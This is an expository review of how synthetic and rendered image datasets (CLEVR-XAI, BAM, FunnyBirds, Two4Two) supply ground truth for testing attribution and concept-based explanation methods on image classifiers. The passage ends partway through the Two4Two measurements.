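# Photorealistic, controllable images for testing explanation methods: rendering and augmented reality

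## Why explanation methods need images with known answers

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, from the picture's pixels, then converts the logits into probabilities. The computation uses millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a particular photograph was classified as "zebra". Explanation methods are meant to identify what in the input, or in the network's internal state, led to the output.

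The methods discussed here produce three kinds of explanation. An *attribution map* (also called a heatmap or saliency map) scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the output. Laid over a photograph of a zebra, it might be bright on the flank and dark on the grass. A *concept-based explanation* explains the output through properties a person can name. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a "zebra" classification explained by a strong similarity to the concept "stripe", measured as the dot product of the network's internal activations and a vector representing the concept. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input that shows what would alter the output, for instance the same animal with its stripes faded until the classifier's output changes to "horse".

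An explanation can look convincing and be wrong. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, recall an earlier finding that some attribution methods give visually identical maps after an experimenter replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones. A correct explanation can also look wrong. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of a training set in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier will learn the cross, so a map that marks the cross will be correct, but a user will judge it a bad map because it is not the one they expected.

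So human approval cannot show whether an explanation is correct. That takes a known right answer, which ordinary photographs don't provide. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need a method to estimate it.

### Why an object's outline is not the answer

Researchers have long used the object's location as a substitute for a known answer, which assumes that the classifier's output depends only on the object. Under this assumption, a good map for the label "cow" should fall on the cow. Many photographs come with hand-drawn boxes or outlines, so researchers can score a map by its overlap with the outline or by whether its highest-scoring pixel lies inside it.

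In the standard counterexample, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial classifier labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites an example of the opposite error, in which a network labelled a lush hillside with no animals as a herd of sheep.

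Those networks are old, but larger, more recent models still have the same problem. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted how often pairs of object classes appear together in COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. It then compared each model's performance on objects in typical combinations with its performance on the same classes in atypical ones. Across five families of recent models, the gap ranged from 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Larger models had a smaller gap but did not eliminate it, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

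Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, separated the two sources of evidence more directly. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, the standard thousand-class collection, and used inpainting software to fill the holes with plausible background. When the objects were shown on a neutral background, the models' accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points. When only the filled-in backgrounds were shown, six representative models still picked the correct class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy might come from traces left by the inpainting, though the wrong guesses also clustered around related classes. When they pasted objects onto progressively less related backgrounds, accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models they tried.

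The models in these experiments rely mostly on the object and partly on its surroundings, in proportions that vary between images and cannot be determined by looking at the photograph. If a classifier answered "cow" partly because of the grass, a map that marks the grass is right, but scoring the map against the cow's outline counts the grass as an error. A classifier may also need only the head, yet, as Arras and colleagues note, overlap scores favour maps that cover the whole animal. Some tasks have no object to outline. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the evidence that a picture is AI-generated is a texture statistic distributed over the image.

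### Why deleting the highlighted pixels is a flawed test

The other common approach needs no known answer and instead tests the map against the classifier. If the marked pixels matter, removing them should lower the probability of the original class. The usual version, the *Deletion* metric, replaces pixels in order of their score, highest first, and plots that probability after each step. A map scores well if the area under the curve is small. *Insertion* adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a map scores well if the probability rises quickly. Both metrics are still widely used to assess maps, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses them as the training target for a network that produces maps.

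A photograph with grey holes in it resembles nothing in the training data. When the probability falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of the picture, and the metric cannot distinguish them. Hooker and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on clean pictures dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on the damaged pictures, reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so most of the drop must have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

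Deletion scores also depend on the value that replaces the pixels. When *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than fifteen attribution methods on the same network, their ranking changed with that value. The effect appears even in a linear model with weights $w_i$, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting input $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the test favours methods that report the product of weight and input. Adding random noise $\xi$ to input $i$ changes the output by $w_i \xi$, so the test then favours methods that report the weight alone.

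Insertion gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score came from images that were still far from the training distribution. None of the fillers they tested, including inpainting, both removed the information and kept the image close to that distribution. They propose a filler computed from the model, which improves this trade-off.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, *remove and retrain* (ROAR). They delete the marked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the result, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The damaged images are familiar to the new network because it was trained on images like them. But, as they acknowledge, it is not the network whose decision the map was supposed to explain. If the original classifier recognised cows by their horns and the map correctly marks the horns, a new network trained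 on images without the horns can learn to use the hide instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the classifier uses. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such confounds. The reason seems to be the shape of the erased regions. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each picture was erased as scattered random pixels, but only 28% when half was erased as one random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on what a classifier uses, but the regions erased using a blurred map are more like the rectangle.

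### Attributes, interventions and two kinds of ground truth

These failures all occur because an experimenter cannot remove one property from a photograph without putting something else in its place. When a program generates the image from a description, the experimenter can instead edit the description and generate the image again.

Some terms follow from this. An *attribute* is a property of the scene that the image generator sets, such as colour, pose, lighting or background. An *intervention* changes one attribute while holding all the others fixed, and it yields *paired images*, two pictures of the same scene that differ in that one respect. If $G$ is the generator, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the attributes and $f$ is the logit of some class, the effect of changing attribute $j$ from $a_j$ to $a_j'$ is

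$$\Delta_j = f\big(G(a_1,\dots,a_j,\dots,a_n)\big) - f\big(G(a_1,\dots,a_j',\dots,a_n)\big).$$

This removes part of the image, as the deletion test does, but leaves no grey hole. If the intervention removes a bird's wing, the generator draws whatever was behind the wing. A wingless bird is still unusual for the classifier, however well drawn, unless the training set included wingless birds. The experimenter can use the generator to add them.

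A *bias* is a correlation between an attribute and the class label, put into the dataset on purpose or by accident. The cross on the X-rays is an accidental bias. An experimenter can use a generator to plant a bias of any strength, for example by making 80% of the cows brown, and then test whether an explanation method reveals it.

*Ground truth* is the independently known answer against which an explanation is scored. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label from the features that influence the model's prediction. For example, a classifier may predict "cow" because of the grass in a picture that is labeled "cow" because of the animal. An explanation of the classifier has to match the features that influence its prediction, even when the classifier shouldn't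 be relying on them. Building the dataset fixes only the features that determine the label. Whether a network learns to use a bias planted in the dataset depends, as Sixt and colleagues observe, on the architecture, the training process and even the random starting weights. The experimenter therefore has to use interventions to measure which features the trained network uses.

### Realism, naturalness and control

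Controlled datasets usually look little like photographs, and people usually ask for more realistic ones. But "realistic" can refer to either realism or naturalness, which differ from each other and from control. *Realism* here means an image looks like a photograph. *Naturalness* means it has the statistics and clutter of real scenes, where objects appear with the things usually found around them, partly hidden and at odd distances. *Control* means the experimenter can set each attribute independently.

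Gairola and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark for their study of context, and its images are realistic but deliberately unnatural. A toaster and a giraffe never appear together in COCO's training photographs, so those photographs can't show how a model handles the pair. They therefore used a text-to-image model to generate photorealistic scenes, including a tier of objects that never co-occur. The scenes are also unnatural in their composition, because the captions specify a minimalist scene with everything fully visible. The experimenters have only partial control over the images. They choose which objects appear, but the layout reaches the image model only as a written caption, and they have no way to turn the giraffe's head while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Only 44.6% of the generated scenes passed the checks and entered the benchmark.

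By contrast, the generator for CLEVR-XAI, the dataset of Arras and colleagues, sets the colour, material, size, shape and position of every object. They describe the result as a realistic testbed. That description fits the rendering, but the pictures show simple geometric solids on a plain grey surface, a scene unlikely to be photographed outside a laboratory.

Images assembled from photographs can also look unrealistic. Yang and Kim cut objects out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into photographs of scenes, such as a dog into a bamboo forest. Sixt and colleagues considered such images unsuitable for tests with people because the images look artificial and can lead viewers to suspect the background.

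### The proposal of 2022

The same paper by Sixt and colleagues ends with the idea of testing explanations on images that are realistic but still controlled. They had tested whether explanations help people discover a classifier's biases, using pictures of abstract animals rendered from simple blocks. They conceded that these pictures lack some properties of photorealistic data, but argued that a method that does poorly on them would probably do poorly on natural images with the same difficulties, such as attributes that overlap in space. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it covers only the methods that fail, so a method that succeeds on coloured blocks might still fail on a street scene.

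In their outlook, Sixt and colleagues then suggest that future work could build "a more realistic, controllable dataset, e.g. using augmented reality". Augmented reality here means rendering an artificial object to fit the camera, light and surfaces of a real photograph, and combining the two. The suggestion is one sentence long, and they give no dataset design, list of attributes or experiment. The only work they cite for it is the 2018 journal version of *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* by Abu Alhaija, Mustikovela and colleagues (2017), which inserted rendered cars into street photographs to train car detectors and did not test explanations.

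## Three ways a controlled dataset supplies the right answer

Three benchmarks published between 2019 and 2023 each give the experimenter a different reason to believe that a network's output depends on a particular part of an image. CLEVR-XAI contains scenes in which everything the network needs is in a known place. BAM includes two networks trained on the same images, only one of which needs the object pasted into them. FunnyBirds contains rendered birds whose parts the experimenter can remove one at a time to measure how much the output changes.

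Researchers ran many of the same attribution methods through all three. Most of these methods start from the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the logit $f$ changes with the value of pixel $i$. *Gradient × input* multiplies it by the pixel's value. *SmoothGrad* averages it over noisy copies of the image, and *VarGrad* takes its variance instead. *Integrated gradients* averages it along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the real image $x$:

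$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

*Guided backpropagation* and *Deconvnet* modify the gradient by discarding negative values as it passes backwards through the network. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the logit among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. *Grad-CAM* uses the coarse feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image, so its attribution maps are smooth blobs.

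### Known location: CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI with the generator of CLEVR, an older test of visual question answering. The network receives a picture and a question about it, and picks one of 28 answers. Each of the 10,000 pictures shows 3 to 10 solids in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes. The researchers made the masks by rendering every scene again with the lights off and a unique colour for each solid.

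A typical simple question is about the material of the tiny cyan sphere in a scene that contains exactly one. The grey surface is the same in every picture and the other objects have no bearing on the question, so a network that reliably gets such questions right must be using the sphere. Asking a different question about the same picture changes which object is relevant, so a method that outlines everything in view will score badly. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions.

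It also has 100,000 complex questions, which involve counting, comparison and spatial relations, and for these it is less obvious which objects are relevant. The generator writes each question as a small program of up to 24 steps, such as "keep the cubes, pick the unique grey one, find what is left of it", and each step returns a set of objects. Arras and colleagues made several masks from these sets. The strictest contains only the objects that the program has to single out. A looser one contains every object returned by any step except the first, which loads the whole scene.

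They score a map in two ways. Let $R_p \ge 0$ be the map's score at pixel $p$, and let the mask $M$ contain $K$ pixels. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask, and *relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that do:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{rank} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_K \cap M\,|}{K}.$$

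For example, a target might cover three pixels of a ten-pixel picture. A map gives the target pixels scores of 6, 1 and 1, gives one background pixel a 2, and gives the rest 0. The mass accuracy is 8/10, or 0.8. The three highest scores are 6, 2 and 1, two of which lie on the target, so the rank accuracy is 2/3. If the background pixel had scored 12 instead of 2, the mass accuracy would drop to 0.4, but the rank accuracy would stay at 2/3.

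Arras and colleagues designed both measures so that a map can score well without covering the whole object. Mass accuracy meets that aim, since a map that marks only the sphere's edge can score 1. Rank accuracy meets it less well, because a perfect score requires the top $K$ pixels to fill the mask exactly.

The tested network was a Relation Network, then among the best on CLEVR. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored only the maps for correct answers. The table gives the averages for the simple questions. Its eleven rows cover ten methods, because excitation backprop is one setting of LRP.

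| Method | Mass on the target | Rank on the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
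| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column uses a mask of all the objects, so it measures only how well a method separates objects from empty surface. Integrated gradients does this almost perfectly but is worse at finding the target object. Guided backpropagation puts more of its score on the empty surface, but about four fifths of what it puts on objects goes to the target. Every picture has at least three objects, so a plain edge detector would put a much smaller share on the target.

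Grad-CAM came last, with about two thirds of its score on empty surface. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the averaging step, which dilutes the gradient. On targets of at least 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the largest gain of any method, which suggests that the regions it highlights are too coarse for small objects. The methods ranked in much the same order on the complex questions, where LRP reached a mass accuracy of 0.82 with the strictest mask.

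These figures are best cases, because the researchers tried several variants of each method and up to ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one score, then reported whichever did best on the benchmark. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with the black baseline its inventors used, and needed a grey baseline to reach the values in the table. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Someone explaining a classifier of real photographs has no mask to tune against and might easily pick a worse variant.

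The ranking also contradicts earlier tests. In one, which replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones, guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. In another, the remove-and-retrain test ROAR, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores. Arras and colleagues suspect that those tests went wrong because they altered the model or the data. It is harder to dismiss the theoretical objection, from an analysis they cite, that LRP and guided backpropagation can produce maps that hardly depend on a network's upper layers. They saw no sign of this in their 12-layer network but concede that it may matter in very deep ones, and most image classifiers in use are much deeper than 12 layers.

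The mask could also be wrong. Nobody removed the cyan sphere to see how the output changed. The argument for the mask relies on the scene's design and the network's accuracy, and it has at least one gap. The masks exclude shadows, but a network could infer an object's shape from its shadow. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which they assume is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so shadows and other surroundings probably had little effect.

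### The same idea on a busy background

The argument for the mask works with any background that is useless for the task, though a plain grey surface makes it simpler. For a dataset published in 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues drew six kinds of shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or hollow) over crowded pages from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. Colour, size, rotation and position are random, and some shapes are very small. All six classes use the same pool of backgrounds, so no background predicts a class, and the test pictures use different pages from the training pictures. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, which they could not have achieved using the background.

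This is a harder test of location than CLEVR-XAI in one respect, because the background is full of edges and small figures that a method might highlight for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The score is the cosine similarity between the map $L$ and the mask $M$, $L \cdot M / (\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert M\rVert)$. Like the overlap scores used on photographs, it rewards full coverage. A map that evenly marks a quarter of the shape's pixels and nothing else scores $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$.

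Domeniconi and colleagues used the dataset to rank evaluation metrics rather than explanation methods. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and checked which metrics, computed without the mask, agreed best with each map's similarity to the mask. *Average Drop*, a widely used metric, agreed least. It measures how much the class probability falls when only the highlighted pixels stay visible, so a map that highlights the entire picture gets a perfect score. Their own metric, ARCC, agreed best. It combines ROAD with a penalty for large maps and a check that the map changes little when the method runs again on the masked picture. ARCC may share some of ROAD's bias toward blurred maps. Domeniconi and colleagues also acknowledge that their pictures lack the variety of objects and textures found in natural scenes.

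A mask has a more basic limit, which Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, raised against CLEVR-XAI: it shows where the evidence lies but not how much each piece of it matters. Their own datasets contain simple shapes, and a formula computes the label from them. In one version the label is 1 if

$$1 \cdot n_1 - 0.5 \cdot n_2 \ge 0,$$

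where $n_1$ and $n_2$ measure how much of two patterns the picture contains, for example the number of circles and squares. They take the weights 1 and 0.5 as the true importance of the patterns, though a network might reach the same labels in another way. To check that the weights matched what the networks had learned, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared them with the output of LIME, an established explanation method. That makes the check circular, because the dataset is supposed to be what tells us whether methods such as LIME work.

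### Known contrast between two networks: BAM

Yang and Kim asked only which of two networks depends more on an object, so they did not need to know exactly how much each one does. They built their benchmark, BAM, by pasting photographs of objects from ten classes into photographs of scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for each pair of classes and 100,000 in all. They discarded scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, then scaled each pasted object to between a third and a half of the scene. Each class of object appears equally often in each class of scene, so knowing one does not help predict the other.

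They then trained two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on these pictures, one with the object labels and the other with the scene labels. In a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest, the dog should have a large effect on the object network's prediction and very little on the scene network's.

Yang and Kim tested this before using it. The object network was right on 91.1% of the composite pictures and on 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, but on only 9.7% when they removed the object, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The scene network scored 94.0% on the composites, 95.5% without the object, and 9.8% with only the object left on grey. The object network's accuracy did not fall when grey replaced the scene, so the filler evidently did little harm.

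To compare the networks, let $G(f)$ be the average score that a method gives to the object's pixels for network $f$, after scaling each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeping only correctly classified pictures. The *model contrast score* is

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

A method that gives the dog an average score of 0.6 in the object network and 0.2 in the scene network has a contrast of 0.4. One that gives it 0.9 and 0.85 has a contrast of only 0.05, though its maps for the object network would look excellent. Taking the difference also prevents an all-black map from getting the best result, as it would if the only requirement were a low score for the dog in the scene network's maps.

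TCAV had the highest contrast, followed closely by Grad-CAM. TCAV is a concept-based method and produces no map. It uses 100 pictures with dogs and 100 without to learn a direction in the network's activations that represents "dog", then measures how often moving in that direction would raise a class's logit.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance by degrees. They trained ten scene networks, the first on a set with dogs in every picture of one scene class, the second on a set with dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog is a strong clue to the label if dogs appear only in bamboo forests, but useless if they appear in every scene. TCAV and Grad-CAM tracked the dog's declining importance closely. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible even when the dog no longer helped the network.

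But the dog's actual importance changed less smoothly than the design suggests. When Yang and Kim removed the dog from the bamboo-forest pictures, accuracy on that class fell by 14 to 21 points in the networks trained with dogs in one to six scene classes. In the networks trained with dogs in seven or more, it changed by at most 2 points. The ten networks therefore fall into two groups, and a method that only distinguished whether the dog mattered would have tracked the change about as well as one that measured its importance finely.

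Another of their measures needs only the scene network. That network did slightly better without the pasted objects, so Yang and Kim infer that the scenery behind an object was worth more to it than the object. A correct map should then give the region a lower average score, $g$, when the object is there than when it is not. The *input dependence rate* is the share of correctly classified pictures for which this holds:

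$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g(x_n^{\text{with}}) < g(x_n^{\text{without}})\,\big].$$

Random regions give about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, but the plain gradient had a low contrast score, so the ranking of the methods depends on the measure.

In most pictures, the scene network became more confident once the object was removed, so the object had been lowering the output. A method that reports the size of an influence but not its direction could correctly mark the dog, yet the input dependence rate would count this as an error.

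Yang and Kim's last test needs no special dataset. They started with a patch of dog pixels and adjusted it until adding it to a picture barely changed the network's logits, though the patch still looked like a dog. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored the region much higher with the patch than without it in over 80% of pictures. Methods that multiply by the pixel values are especially prone to this, because a conspicuous patch raises the product whether or not the network uses it.

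Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI and near the top in BAM, while guided backpropagation did well in CLEVR-XAI and badly in BAM. The results differ partly because the benchmarks measure different things. BAM's objects are large and its scores are averaged over a whole region, so a coarse heatmap loses little, whereas CLEVR-XAI penalises any attribution that falls outside a small object. Sharp outlines help in CLEVR-XAI, but they count against a method in BAM if they remain when the object is no longer important to the network. The networks also differed, so the disagreement has no single clear cause.

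### Known effect of removal: FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured importance on the network under test itself. Their dataset contains cartoon-style renderings of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails. These make 2,592 possible birds, from which they drew 50 at random. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary between images. There are 50,000 training and 500 test images, and a human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

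The generator can draw any bird without its beak, so the experimenter can compare the logit with and without the beak. To train the network on such birds, Hesse and colleagues randomly removed between zero and five parts from each bird in half of the training images. When a bird with missing parts could belong to several species, the training target treats all of them as equally correct. The researchers also confirmed that networks do no better than chance when all five parts are missing, so the background doesn't reveal the species.

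The *single-deletion score* compares two rankings of the five parts. One comes from the explanation, usually by adding up the map's scores within each part. The other comes from the drop in the logit when the generator leaves that part out. If $\rho_n$ is the Spearman rank correlation between them for image $n$, the score is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n ,$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, 0.5 for no correlation and 0 for reversed ones. Suppose the logit falls by 6 without the wings, 4 without the tail, 2 without the feet, 1 without the beak and 0.5 without the eyes. A map ranks them tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes. Four parts are one place out, so with five parts $\rho = 1 - 6 \cdot 4/(5 \cdot 24) = 0.8$, and the score for this image is 0.9.

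Hesse and colleagues call this dimension *correctness* and add two more. *Completeness* combines several checks on whether the parts marked as important are the ones the network needs. For example, the prediction should stay the same when only those parts remain and change when they are removed, and the explanation should not mark parts whose removal makes no difference. *Contrastivity* tests whether the explanation changes with the class. They pick two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and generate an explanation for each species' logit. Each explanation should favour the two parts its species shares with the bird, and guessing would score about 0.5.

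They evaluated 24 combinations of network and method. The table shows correctness, then contrastivity, for four methods that they ran on all three general-purpose networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. RISE masks the image at random many times and scores each pixel by the network's average score for the class when that pixel is visible.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
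|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.67 |

Grad-CAM was one of the best methods on VGG16, but on the transformer it could not distinguish one species' parts from another's. Its average score over the three dimensions fell from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the transformer. When Hesse and colleagues retrained networks and repeated the evaluation for two other methods, the average changed by less than 0.04, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain drops this large. Benchmarks that use only one network, such as CLEVR-XAI and BAM, cannot reveal such differences.

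The methods were fairly good at finding the parts that matter but poor at ranking them. The best completeness score was 0.97, while no combination scored above 0.79 for correctness, a score that corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58.

Some of that shortfall may come from the score itself. If only two parts have a real effect on the logit, the order of the other three is noise, and a method that ranks the two correctly and the rest at random would average 0.9. If only one part matters, the average would be 0.75, close to the best scores anyone obtained. How bad a score of 0.7 is therefore depends on how often the networks relied on only one or two parts.

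Hesse and colleagues also caution that giving each part its own importance assumes a simplified model that processes the parts separately, and the real network may not work that way. Suppose a species has both a unique tail and unique wings. If either is removed, the other still identifies the bird, and the logit may hardly change. The measured importance of both is then close to zero, although removing them together would leave too little information to recognize the bird reliably. This can realistically happen, since only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are used and a few parts are often enough to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues defend the simplification by noting that most explanations also score each feature separately, so there would be nothing to compare a more complex truth with.

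BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, had the best overall average, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it did well because its processing is closer to the part-by-part processing that an attribution map implies. Yet its correctness was only 0.76, so interactions between distant parts of the image are probably not the whole problem.

Because the ground truth is a list of parts rather than a mask of pixels, the benchmark can also handle explanations that are not attribution maps. However, Hesse and colleagues warn that comparisons across explanation types are not entirely fair. For example, LIME, as used here, only labels regions as important or not, so it has no ranking to score, and the zeros in its correctness and contrastivity columns mean "undefined".

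They designed separate checks for two methods. One of them, ProtoPNet, is a classifier that justifies its output by matching patches of the picture to patches from the training images, called prototypes. For a person to accept a match, both patches should show the same part, such as a beak. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 shared any bird part with their prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% included four or five parts, too many to single one out. ProtoPNet classified 94% of the birds correctly, but its correctness score was 0.24, which means its ranking of the parts tended to run opposite to the measured one.

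The other check tested a counterfactual method that looks for regions to swap between two pictures so that the classifier's output changes from one species to the other. Even when two birds in the same pose differed in only one part, the method proposed an average of 1.65 swaps between regions that had no part in common, such as an eye and a neck. The average rose to 2.75 when about four parts differed. Both checks depend on knowing exactly which pixels belong to which part, but they measure whether an explanation would make sense to a person. A network might respond to the similarity between an eye and a neck, in which case the explanation would be correct even though it seems odd.

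The birds look like toys. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts but left them out because the scores hardly changed. Later work has kept the simple style or simplified it further. Domeniconi and colleagues used FunnyBirds in 2026 as a second test of their metrics, and found that ARCC and ROAD agreed with the benchmark's score about equally well. Also in 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the removal test to other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species because some had differed only in colour. They then turned each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along the edge, so removing a wing changes the corresponding stretch of the series.

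Their time-series classifier was weak, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63, against 0.89 for the silhouettes. They argue that this does no harm, because the removal test measures what the model responds to, whether or not its answers are right. A test that relies on a mask does need an accurate model, because if a network in CLEVR-XAI often gave wrong answers, there would be little reason to think it was looking at the right object.

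## Two4Two: biased attributes, measured effects and human tests

A bird in FunnyBirds either has a beak or lacks one, and the beak occupies its own patch of pixels. Many attributes that could bias a classifier are harder to isolate. Colour, for example, varies by degrees and covers the same pixels as shape and texture, so a user who sees the whole object highlighted on an attribution map can't tell which of the three the classifier used.

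Two4Two, the dataset behind the 2022 proposal, has attributes of this kind. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) released it as a software library that renders images in Blender, a 3D program. Sixt and colleagues then used it to test whether explanations help people discover what a network relies on.

The images show two invented animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and two legs at each end. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair slides parallel to the spine, inwards for Peeky and outwards for Stretchy. A number between 0 and 1 sets this pair's position, and only this attribute defines the class. Nine other attributes vary continuously: the colour of the animal and of the background (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), the bend of the spine, three rotation angles, and the animal's horizontal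 and vertical position.

### Writing a bias into the sampling

The two classes overlap by design. Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 upwards, and both are equally likely between 0.48 and 0.52. Leg position can't distinguish the classes in this range, which encourages a network to use other clues.

Sixt and colleagues planted biases in colour and block shape, but only colour helps identify the class in the overlap, where leg position is ambiguous. There, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Outside the overlap, this correlation gradually fades to zero. Animals with leg positions below 0.45 have mostly cubic blocks and those above 0.55 mostly round ones, but between 0.45 and 0.55 every shape is equally likely. Shape therefore correlates with the class over the whole dataset, but only because of animals whose leg position already identifies their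 class. The background and the animal's posture vary independently of the class.

About 4 to 8% of the images fall in the overlap, depending on how the sampler spreads the leg positions. A network that used the legs alone and guessed within the overlap would be right about 96 to 98% of the time. Sixt and colleagues' network reached 96.7%, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether it had learned to use colour.

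### Measuring what the network uses

To find out, Sixt and colleagues intervened on one attribute at a time and compared the network's logit before and after. Because there are only two classes, the network has a single logit, whose sign gives the predicted class. They recorded how often the prediction flipped and the median size of the logit change. They also measured how much of the logit change a straight line could explain. If $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the attribute in image pair $n$, $\Delta f_n$ is the change in the logit, and $c + \beta\,\Delta a_n$ is the best-fitting line, this share is

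$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (\Delta f_n - c - \beta\,\Delta a_n)^2}{\sum_n (\Delta f_n - \overline{\Delta f})^2}.$$

| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
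| Background colour | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

A random new leg position belongs to the other class about half the time, so the flip rate of 41.68% is not far below the maximum. Colour also stands out. But shape flips hardly more predictions than bending, which is unrelated to the class, and shape's median logit change is smaller than that of bending or rotation. From these two columns alone, an experimenter could not justify calling shape relevant and bending irrelevant. Almost any change to an image near the class boundary probably flips its prediction, which would give every attribute a flip rate of a few percent.

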